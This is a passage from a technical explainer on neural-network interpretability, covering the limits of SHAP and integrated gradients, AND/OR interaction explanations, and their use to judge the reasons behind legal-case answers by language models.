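An input can get the same attribution score in two models even if increasing it slightly raises one model's output and lowers the other's. For example, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. An attribution method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method gives the input $x = 1$ a score of 1 for both functions. But if $x$ were a loan applicant's income and the output were the chance of approval, a small increase in income from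 $x = 1$ would raise the applicant's chance under $f$ and lower it under $h$.

The main theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near an input, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity be the chance of reporting "falling" when it is true, and specificity the chance of not reporting it when "rising" is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

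$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than a coin flip. The proof works by leaving the model unchanged near the input and altering it further away, until the score takes any value one likes.

This is a worst-case result for model classes at least as flexible as ordinary neural networks, and attribution might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples. For each example, they varied one input at a time to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They then tried to predict the answers from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some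 of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images, where each variable was a single pixel.

SHAP is arguably meant only to explain how an output differs from a baseline, but people also use it to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. To find out whether a model responds to an input, they recommend changing that input and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would reliably detect whether a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark.

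### Newer tests on language models

Attribution scores are harder to interpret for language models. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a request to explain "the output" is ambiguous when a model writes one token at a time, because each token becomes an input for the next. The scores could apply to one token or the whole answer, and they could be calculated with the earlier tokens held fixed or allowed to change.

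Nguyen also found that completeness can fail in practice for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the model may switch subnetworks, and the scores then no longer add up to the change in the model's output. Keeping the same subnetworks throughout reduces the error substantially.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to features inside a model. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit and measured whether SHAP's scores ranked the features affected by the edit above randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, SHAP reached 0.792 when the edit inserted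 something but only 0.520 when it removed something. The output that the scores were meant to explain moved in the expected direction for only 70 to 77% of the edits, so the test itself may account for some of the weakness.

### When scores are enough

Attribution has found serious faults without any knowledge of a model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier (not a neural network) that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list of words showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem that the accuracy score had hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Because LIME only needs a model's outputs, it would work equally well on a model available only through an online service.

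*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used attribution to diagnose errors by language models, such as inserting a comma in a text that was supposed to have none. For each of 60 errors, the researchers ranked the input tokens by score and masked them, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network and divides it up at each layer, but sometimes failed with a plain gradient method. The scores give developers a place to start investigating, but removing an error this way does not prove that the scores found its cause, because masking can disturb a model in other ways.

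Input attribution is enough to answer some questions. If a model is a weighted sum, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and its inputs are independent, the SHAP score of input $j$ is $w_j$ times the difference between that input's value and its average. Together with the weights, these scores describe the whole calculation. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a plain gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change.

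Attribution can also help researchers search for a mechanism. They can compute gradients with respect to an attention head's activation instead of a pixel to estimate the importance of every component without ablating each one. The quality of these estimates varies by task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how well the components they select preserve a model's performance (higher is better). On one test of subject-verb agreement, multiplying activations by their gradients scored 1.21, nearly as high as the 1.25 for integrated gradients. On addition, it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 1.20. A new method that learns which components to keep scored 1.51 on agreement and 1.89 on addition. Even a good ranking only helps researchers choose which components to investigate.

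Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and for a first audit, but insufficient for explaining how a network computes its answer. They reserve mechanistic analysis for harder tasks, such as detecting intentions that do not show in the outputs, guaranteeing behaviour beyond the inputs tested, or showing that a model lacks a capability. Tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present, and attribution scores cannot show that one is absent because each set explains one output for one input.

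The model's outputs for the four masked states are enough to answer the doctor's question about fever and cough. They show whether the prediction requires both symptoms or only one. The Shapley formula loses this information by averaging over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added.

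## Rewriting a network's output as AND and OR interactions

A doctor can easily read the four masked outputs for fever and cough, but ten symptoms would give 1,024 outputs, too many for anyone to work out the model's logic by reading them. Zhang's group compresses such a table of outputs into a short list of interactions that reproduces it almost exactly. The list separates the effect of a combination of symptoms from the effects of the individual symptoms.

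### The Harsanyi formula

The economist John Harsanyi published the underlying formula in 1963. It measures what a coalition of players achieves beyond what its smaller groups already achieve. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to the inputs of a network. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the inputs in $T$ are present. The effect of a set $S$ is then

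$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. For a single input this is $v(A) - v(\varnothing)$, the change when A appears alone. For a pair it is

$$I(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is whatever the pair adds beyond the two separate changes. Mathematicians call this a Möbius transform, and *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on computing it faster, describes the result as the "pure" contribution of a set.

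The formula separates the three functions to which Shapley values gave identical scores:

| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides each set's effect equally among its members. A gets half of 1 for AND, 1 minus a half for OR, and its own 0.5 for the sum, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases.

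### Adding OR terms

The −1 in the OR column corrects a double count, since either symptom alone already produces the full diagnosis. More inputs require more of these corrections. If a network recognizes sky from any one of ten blue patches, a person would call that one rule, but the formula yields 1,023 terms, each +1 or −1.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore added a second kind of interaction:

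$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N\setminus T)$$

Here $N\setminus T$ means all inputs except those in $T$. For the OR function, the pair now has an effect of $-(1-1-1+0) = 1$ and each symptom alone has no effect, so one term replaces three. The ten blue patches also need only one term. Li and Zhang give the example of a film review containing "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make the review negative.

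The full explanation of an output uses both kinds. For a masked state $x'$, the logical model adds up every interaction that the state triggers:

$$h(x') = \sum_{S} I_{\text{and}}(S)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{and}}(S\mid x') + \sum_{S} I_{\text{or}}(S)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{or}}(S\mid x')$$

The first indicator equals 1 if all the inputs in $S$ are present, and the second equals 1 if at least one is. The output $v$ is usually the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the correct class or the next token. A probability $p$ of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2.

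This model has about twice as many terms as there are masked outputs, so infinitely many lists fit. Zhang and colleagues choose one by solving

$$\min \sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |h(x') - v(x')| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every masked state } x'.$$

Minimizing a sum of absolute values tends to make many of them exactly zero. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 2% of the average difference between the outputs for a full input and a fully masked one. It prevents small fluctuations in the output from adding terms.

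### What is true of any function

Zhang's group calls the close fit between the list and the network "universal matching" and proves it as a theorem, but the theorem holds for any function. With two inputs, for example, $v(\varnothing) + I(A) + I(B) + I(A,B)$ equals $v(A,B)$ because all the other terms cancel.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning that uses the method, writes out the proof for sets of any size. Suppose we add up the effects of all the subsets of $S$. The output of a smaller set $L$ enters the effect of every set between $L$ and $S$, with alternating signs, so its total weight is

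$$\sum_{m=0}^{|S|-|L|} (-1)^m \binom{|S|-|L|}{m} = 0.$$

The argument uses only the values of $v(S)$, so it does not depend on training or even on having a network. A list of AND and OR interactions would match a table of 1,024 random numbers just as exactly, provided the list could be as long as necessary.

How long the list has to be is an empirical question, and it could have been very long. Suppose a function outputs 1 when an odd number of its ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Each single input then has an AND effect of 1, each pair −2, each triple 4, and so on up to −512 for all ten, so every combination of inputs has a nonzero effect. Ren and colleagues name this parity task as a case where interactions are not sparse, along with outputs that contain random noise or follow a periodic function such as a sine wave.

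### How short the lists are

Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the lists for three kinds of network: four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 100 sentences, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbikes. Each input had only nine or ten variables. For sentences, the researchers selected meaningful words or phrases by hand. For photographs, they divided an early layer's activations into a 5 × 5 grid and took the ten blocks with the highest average activation. For motorbikes, they used nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel.

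Ten variables have about 2,000 possible interactions. The average number with a noticeable effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network, and did not change much with model size. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), an earlier paper from the group, found about 20 to 80 per input.

The researchers then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, about 5% of the possible terms, and compared the logical model's outputs with the network's on every masked state. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. This is strong evidence that a short list of interactions can summarize the network's outputs on these states, but not that it can predict outputs on new ones, because the fitting procedure had already used every masked state in the test.

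### Why the lists are short

The fitting problem favours short lists, but it cannot produce one for every function. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for properties of a network's outputs that would make a short list possible. Their argument uses only averages. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average output over all masked states in which exactly $k$ of the $n$ inputs are present. The first condition, monotonicity, is that this average rises with $k$: the network grows more confident, on average, as it receives more of the input. The other is smoothness, which limits how abruptly the rise can speed up or slow down:

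$$\left|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

An example with ten inputs shows why averages restrict interactions. When five inputs are present, a given pair is complete in 10 of every 45 masked states, but a given set of eight is never complete. That set is complete in one state in 45 when eight inputs are present, in one in five when nine are, and always when all ten are. If interactions among eight inputs had a large combined effect, the average output would rise sharply as the last inputs were added, which smoothness rules out unless other terms compensate.

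The averages therefore constrain $A^{(j)}$, the sum of the effects of all interactions of order $j$ (those with $j$ inputs), taken separately for AND and OR. Let $M$ be the smallest total of $|A^{(j)}|$ over all orders that can reproduce the averages within the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of interactions stronger than $\epsilon$ is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

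The factor $\eta$ accounts for cancellation. If one pair has an effect of +1 and another has −1, they cancel in $A^{(2)}$, but both must be on the list. $\eta$ is the total of $|A^{(j)}|$ divided by the total of all the individual absolute effects, so it is 1 when nothing cancels and 0 when everything does. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 125 terms if $\eta$ is 0.4 and 500 if it is 0.1. The theorem does not determine how large $\eta$ is, and a network with enough cancellation could satisfy both conditions and still need a long list.

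Zhang and colleagues instead measured $\eta$, which averaged 0.376 in language models and exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs. In image classifiers it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. The claim that the lists are short therefore rests partly on a theorem and partly on measurements of the networks the group has examined.

An earlier version of the theorem, by Ren and colleagues, assumed monotonicity, no interactions above a certain order, and a limit on how fast confidence falls as more of the input is removed. They checked it on three language models with 1,000 sentences. Monotonicity held for 84.5 to 89.9% of the sentences. The average list had about 30 to 50 AND interactions out of 1,024, while the theorem's upper bound was 184 to 293. Sentences that violated monotonicity also had fairly short lists, with averages of 43 to 80, so the conditions are sufficient but apparently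 not necessary.

### The same terms in other inputs and other networks

The 83% coverage that Zhang and colleagues found for photographs of people with glasses is evidence that a short list of interactions is not just an accident of one input. For motorbikes, a similar dictionary of the 100 most frequent interactions covered 68.7%. Both figures are well above the 10% or so that 100 random interactions would cover. But nine variables allow at most 90 AND and OR interactions of one or two variables, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. Some of the coverage may therefore reflect a general tendency to use small sets of variables, rather than the same particular sets.

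Lou and colleagues compared lists of interactions between language models given the same prompt and the same next token. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. For a typical prompt, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. The shared interactions still accounted for most of the score, including 61 to 77% of it among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B.

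That percentage depends on Lou and colleagues' method, which adds up the shared and non-shared effects separately and then compares the sizes of the two totals. Suppose a model has shared effects of 3 in total and two non-shared effects, +5 and −4. The non-shared total is 1, so the shared effects are credited with 75% of the score, although the non-shared effects are individually stronger. Lou and colleagues regard such cancelling effects as noise, but the effects cancel only while all the relevant words are present. If the +5 belongs to words A and B and the −4 to A and C, masking C removes the −4 and leaves the +5. The shared effects describe the model's answer to the full prompt well, but the non-shared effects are also needed to describe how the model responds to changes in the prompt.

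### More than one list for the same network

The AND formula gives exactly one answer for a given table of outputs, but adding OR terms allows more than one. In the simplest example, the sum function from the table above, two different lists of effects reproduce all four outputs. The first has an effect of 0.5 for each symptom. The second has an AND interaction of 0.5 and an OR interaction of 0.5 between the two symptoms. The absolute effects add up to 1 in both lists, so both solve the fitting problem equally well. However, a doctor would conclude from the first list that the symptoms act independently and from the second that they interact.

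Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, explained the same sentence and the same language model, BERT, twice, changing only the starting values of the fitting procedure. The two sets of top-100 interactions overlapped by 21%. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, make stability under reasonable perturbations a basic requirement for interpretation methods, and so small an overlap is hard to reconcile with it. Such interactions are also hard to call the network's own "primitive inference patterns", as the group does, if a different random start would have produced mostly different ones.

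Chen and colleagues address this by explaining several networks together. For each set of inputs, their procedure mainly penalizes the strongest effect found in any of the networks, so once one network has an interaction, including it for the others adds little to the penalty. The resulting lists of interactions agree more and are only slightly longer, but the fitting itself favors agreement. Zhang and colleagues cite this procedure for their comparison of language models, so part of the agreement they report may come from the method.

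Noise adds to the instability. If each masked output contains an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the effect of a set $S$ has variance $2^{|S|}\sigma^2$, because the formula combines $2^{|S|}$ outputs. For a set of ten inputs, the typical error is 32 times as large as in a single output. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for some of this error. Interactions between one or two inputs are much safer to interpret than those between eight or nine.

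### Ten chosen variables and a masking value

Computing an exact list of interactions, like computing exact Shapley values, requires running the network on every masked state, about a million for 20 inputs. The experiments therefore use nine or ten variables, even for prompts with many more words, and leave the rest of the input unmasked. In the phrase "never fails to impress", "fails" contributes to praise only because of "never". If "fails" is one of the ten variables and "never" is not, the list will show "fails" as a positive word on its own. Lou and colleagues picked their ten words at random from the meaningful words in each prompt, which avoids favouring a particular result but does not prevent this problem.

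The list of interactions also depends on what replaces a masked input. Take a network that multiplies two numbers and receives $a = b = 1$. If masking sets a number to 0, the explanation is a single AND interaction with an effect of 1. If masking sets it to 0.5, the outputs for the four possible maskings are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The explanation then has a constant of 0.25 and three terms of 0.25 each, one for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the pair. Both lists are correct, because each describes the difference between the input and a particular baseline.

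Finally, the list covers only masked versions of one input, so it can miss a rule like the sleeper agent's. For a language model, it also covers only one token of the answer. Lou and colleagues accept that it may therefore miss much of what happens in multi-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe the list as a projection of the network's logic that is not fully equivalent to the function.

### Longer inputs and a different vocabulary

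A group at Berkeley has attacked the problem of cost. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, explain inputs with up to about 1,000 variables. They report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise, and they replace it with a Fourier transform:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the inputs in $T$ are present. Unlike AND terms, these terms are independent of one another, so errors don't grow with the size of $T$.

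SPEX also avoids checking every set of inputs. With 100 inputs, there are about 75 million sets of five alone. Kang and colleagues choose the masks using an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important set leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs, which the algorithm decodes to identify the set. This takes about 20,000 runs of the network for 100 inputs, and it works only if a few interactions dominate.

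*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs by a further factor of ten. When a large set matters, the sets made by removing one of its members usually matter too; this was true more than 80% of the time in two tasks. Decision trees pick up such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains a collection of small trees to predict the model's outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms did as well as the much longer list in the trees.

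These results are the best outside support for the Shanghai group's central finding, because they use far longer inputs and do not depend on ten chosen words. The test is also harder, because Butler and colleagues scored each explanation on 1,000 random masks, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a good score requires predicting outputs that were not used to fit the explanation. By including interactions, ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15 to 25% better than a method that scored each input separately. Sanchez and Yu, one of whom helped to develop SPEX, caution that researchers have tested it on only a few datasets.

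But a function with a short list of Fourier terms may have a long list of AND and OR interactions, or vice versa. The parity function needs all 1,023 AND terms but only two Fourier terms, one of them a constant. A single AND between five inputs becomes 32 Fourier terms of equal size. Converting between the two forms can therefore introduce errors if a method has discarded small terms. By default, ProxySPEX keeps the fewest terms that account for 95% of the total squared size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) found that on one dataset, raising the threshold to 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the terms and barely improved the resulting interaction scores. Its method calculates the scores directly from the trees, without the Fourier step.

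## Judging a network by its inference patterns

A short list of interactions can match a network's outputs almost exactly and still consist of bad reasons. The list behind a correct diagnosis might contain fever and cough, but also the name of the hospital. Accuracy on test data does not distinguish between these reasons. Zhang's group has tried to tell good interactions from bad ones by comparing the network with a second network and by asking experts.

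### Comparison with a second network

An interaction generalizes if it also helps to classify inputs that the network never saw in training. Researchers could look for the same interaction in test inputs, but He and colleagues point out that for text this would mean searching a great many samples. Their shortcut is to train a second network, the baseline, on the test data. They give both networks the same input and extract the interactions from each. An interaction $S$ counts as generalizable if

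$$|I_{\text{base}}(S)| > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad I(S)\cdot I_{\text{base}}(S) > 0.$$

An interaction passes if its effect in the baseline exceeds a small threshold $\tau$ in magnitude and has the same sign as in the network under examination. For example, if red features and a long beak together add 0.8 to the flamingo score in the examined network, the interaction passes if they add 0.5 in the baseline, but fails if their effect there is −0.5 or close to zero. The method assumes that the baseline has captured the patterns in the test data.

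Zhang and colleagues applied this test to VGG-16, an image classifier. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a standard collection, into halves, trained one network on each, and treated the second half as the test set. For each order, or number of variables in an interaction, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from generalizable interactions. After 256 epochs, or passes through the training data, the share was over 70% for interactions of one variable but only 32.75% for interactions of six. The share was 42.7% for positive effects, which raise the score of the correct class, and 31.6% for negative ones.

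Some of the remainder has causes other than overfitting. Two networks can differ even when they learn from the same data, and the fitting procedure can produce different lists for the same network. Noise also affects complex interactions most, so they would match less often even if they generalized as well as simple ones. Comparing two networks trained on the same half of the data with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is unrelated to the data.

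In another respect, the test is too lenient, because both halves come from the same collection and share its quirks. If surgeons' ink marks appeared around suspicious spots in both halves of a skin-lesion dataset, both networks would probably learn to rely on them, and the interaction would pass. The comparison can expose patterns that a network has memorized from its own examples, but not misleading patterns that occur throughout the data.

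A different measure needs no second network. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, describe how to average each interaction's effect over the training inputs and over the test inputs, and then compare the two lists of averages:

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\sum_S \min(D_{\text{train}}(S),\, D_{\text{test}}(S))}{\sum_S \max(D_{\text{train}}(S),\, D_{\text{test}}(S))}$$

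Positive and negative effects have separate entries, so no entry is below zero. If a single interaction averaged 0.6 in training and 0.3 in testing, the similarity would be 0.5. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* used this measure on three image classifiers and a small language model, and again found that simple interactions generalize better than complex ones.

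### How interactions change during training

If complex interactions generalize worse, the time at which they appear might show when a network starts to overfit. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) tracked interactions through training and found two phases. A network with random starting weights has mostly medium-order interactions. This may be partly because more of them are possible, since ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase, the medium- and high-order interactions shrink and the low-order ones grow. In the second, interactions of higher and higher order appear. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss starts to widen.

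*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same sequence in image classifiers, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Its curves show the relative strength of interactions, because the researchers rescaled the effects at each epoch to compensate for the growth of the network's outputs. A falling curve can therefore mean that other interactions grew faster.

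He and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the middle phase, the network is already learning more complex interactions, which generalize less well, but its test loss is still falling. The new interactions are mostly useless on new data only in the last phase. Stopping training as soon as complex interactions appear would therefore miss some of the improvement in test loss.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the link in reverse by taking well-trained networks and deliberately adding patterns that do not generalize. The new interactions were mostly of medium order, like those that appear during overfitting. In the overfitting experiments, however, they measured new interactions by the absolute change in strength at each order, which counts a loss of strength the same as a gain.

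Totals for each order can hide changes in individual interactions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tracked each interaction in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*. They measured interactions between the ten main directions in which a middle layer's activations varied during training, rather than between inputs. Some interactions remained stable, some started strong and faded, and others appeared and later vanished. Some switched from supporting a class to opposing it, and others kept fluctuating. This record shows trial and error in more detail than the two phases do, but the directions mix several meanings, so an expert could not easily judge whether a given interaction was sensible.

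### What the 2024 proof assumes

The 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues also offers a mathematical proof of the two phases. It treats learning as a regression problem. For one input, let $y_S$ be the fully trained network's output when only the variables in $S$ are present. At any earlier point in training, the proof takes the network's interaction effects $w_T$ to be the ones that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(y_S - \sum_T w_T\,\big(J_T(S) + \epsilon_T\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

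$J_T(S)$ is 1 if all variables in $T$ are present and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon_T$ is random noise with variance $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$. In this account, training is a gradual decrease in $\sigma^2$.

A case with only one interaction, of $k$ variables, shows the effect. All $k$ variables are present in one masked state out of every $2^k$, and the minimum is at

$$w = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k\sigma^2},$$

where $w^*$ is the effect in the fully trained network. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, an interaction of one variable already has 96% of its final effect, but an interaction of five variables has only 9%. When $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0001, the second figure rises to 91%. Simple interactions therefore come first and complex ones catch up as the noise declines. Ren and colleagues solve the problem for all interactions together and confirm numerically that the balance shifts in this way.

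The proof assumes that noise falls during training, that the noise terms are independent, and that their variance doubles with each additional variable; it does not follow gradient descent step by step. It also starts from the interactions of the fully trained network, so it cannot predict which ones a network will learn. To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers chose the value of $\sigma^2$ that best matched the network at each epoch. The close match shows that one adjustable number can describe how the balance between orders changes, but the fit does not predict when complex interactions will appear.

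The first phase has a looser explanation, in which the random starting interactions settle into the solution for high noise. The formula also does not use test data, so the connection with overfitting comes from the separate finding that complex interactions generalize less well. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) list the two-phase account among the strengths of interaction theory, but still call a first-principles explanation of neural networks an open problem.

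### The reasons behind correct legal judgments

Two networks can rely on the same bad reason, so for some purposes a person has to judge the reasons. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), another study from Zhang's group, did this for legal cases. It examined two general language models and two legal ones, SaulLM and BAI-Law, using 100 cases for each task. Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases from each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labeled each phrase relevant, irrelevant or forbidden by majority vote. Forbidden phrases are sensitive but misleading, such as those describing what someone other than the defendant did.

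In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, leaving him slightly injured. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. For a judgment on Andy, "bit" and "slightly injured" are relevant, "morning" is irrelevant, and "with a shovel" and "death" are forbidden.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The effect of an OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' portion counts. If $R_S$ is the reliable part of the effect $I_S$, the overall score is

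$$s = \frac{\sum_S |R_S|}{\sum_S |I_S|}.$$

The study reports that over half of the interactions were unreliable, even though the models' answers were correct. In Andy's case, SaulLM correctly answered "assault", but 58.5% of the total effect was unreliable. "Slightly injured" added 0.47 to the score for assault and "bit" added 0.33, while "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "death" subtracted 1.04.

The result varied a great deal from case to case:

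| Case | Phrases marked relevant | Reliable share, SaulLM | Reliable share, BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy punches Bob in a fight | 4 of 10 | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Andy bites Charlie, Bob kills him | 4 of 10 | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Two men rob Andy | 3 of 10 | 81–84% | 79–87% |

The range in the last row comes from changing Andy's occupation. For comparison, if each phrase had the same effect and there were no combinations, the reliable share would be 40% in the first two cases and 30% in the third. Both models did far better than this baseline in the fight and the robbery, but hardly better in the case where Andy and Bob did different things and only Andy was judged.

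Part of that low score may come from the scoring rule. Suppose "death" on its own lowers the network's score for assault by 1, but "hit" and "death" together raise it by 1 because the fuller text makes it clearer that Bob killed Charlie. With the full text, the two effects cancel, so Charlie's death correctly has no effect on the judgment on Andy. The rule still counts both effects as unreliable because both involve forbidden phrases. The study found that positive and negative effects largely cancelled, usually by more than 60%, and treats this as a sign of ambiguity or noise, but some of the cancellation could be correction of this kind. A more direct test would be to mask all four forbidden phrases in the full text and see whether the answer changes.

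The rule can also miss a real fault. When the researchers changed the robbery victim's occupation from judge to volunteer or programmer, SaulLM's answer changed from "robbery" to "not mentioned", but it stayed the same when they changed the occupation to lawyer or policeman. This is strong evidence of bias in that case, and it does not depend on the theory of interactions. Yet the share of interactions counted as reliable hardly changed. One interaction that weakened, from 0.22 to 0.06, combined the victim's occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", and it counted as reliable because "belongings" was a relevant phrase.

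The percentages don't estimate how often models use bad reasons in ordinary legal work, because the researchers chose simple cases, shortened them, and added irrelevant phrases about emotions and occupations to look for particular faults. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Most of the effects came from one or a few phrases, which the study argues challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. But its prompt asked for the charge in one word, so the models could not reason in writing. The finding also shows why an interaction's order is a poor measure of its quality. Low-order interactions generalize better in image classifiers, but a legal judgment may depend on a combination of who acted, what they did and what resulted.

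### Communicative learning

Zhang and colleagues want people to inspect a network's logic and tune it at the level of interactions, as a complement to end-to-end training. They call this communicative learning. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, had already used the name differently, for a formalism in which a teacher and a student learn by modelling each other's minds. Goodfire's intentional design has a similar aim to Zhang's proposal but relies on tools for looking inside the network.

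So far, the evidence covers inspection much better than tuning:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Extract a short list of interactions for one input | Demonstrated with nine or ten chosen variables |
| Check the list against a second network | Demonstrated on image classifiers |
| Check the list against experts' opinions | Demonstrated on legal cases |
| Use complex interactions as a signal to stop training or drop examples | Suggested in the 2024 paper on learning dynamics |
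| Change a chosen interaction in a trained network | Proposed |

Zhang and colleagues mention communicative learning only in their abstract, and none of their experiments edits a network. The legal study identifies unreliable interactions but does not try to remove them. Cheng and colleagues did alter trained networks, but they added unwanted patterns to see what interactions would result, rather than selecting an interaction and correcting it.

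Zhang and colleagues give no recipe for tuning. One possibility would be to add a penalty to the training loss for a set $B$ of unwanted interactions:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{S\in B}|I_\theta(S)|$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since an AND effect is a sum of the network's outputs on masked inputs, backpropagation could calculate how each weight affects it. Computing the effect of an interaction between five phrases would require 32 runs of the network for every input at every training step. Developers would also have to check that training had not shifted the same bad reason into another interaction.

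Specifying what should change is harder. "With a shovel" should not count against Andy, but it is central to the case against Bob. Penalizing the phrase wherever it appears would damage the judgment on Bob, and penalizing it only in questions about Andy might not improve the network's judgments in other cases with two offenders. The correction needs to change how the network connects actions with people, but a list of phrases does not show where or how the network makes those connections.

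## Finding features and circuits inside a network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out where and how it connects actions with people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, propose what each part does, test the proposals and revise the ones that fail. The first step is hard because it is not obvious what the parts of a trained network are.

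### Why single neurons mislead

Neurons are the natural candidates for features, and in the early layers of InceptionV1 they worked well. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons, called a direction, and every neuron takes part in several features.

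Two neurons can hold three features in this way if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0),\qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, which ReLU turns into 0, so the later layer gets the right answer. If the second and third features occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the later layer measures only 0.5 for each of those two. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. Someone who studied only the first neuron would see it change for all three features and could not tell what it represents.

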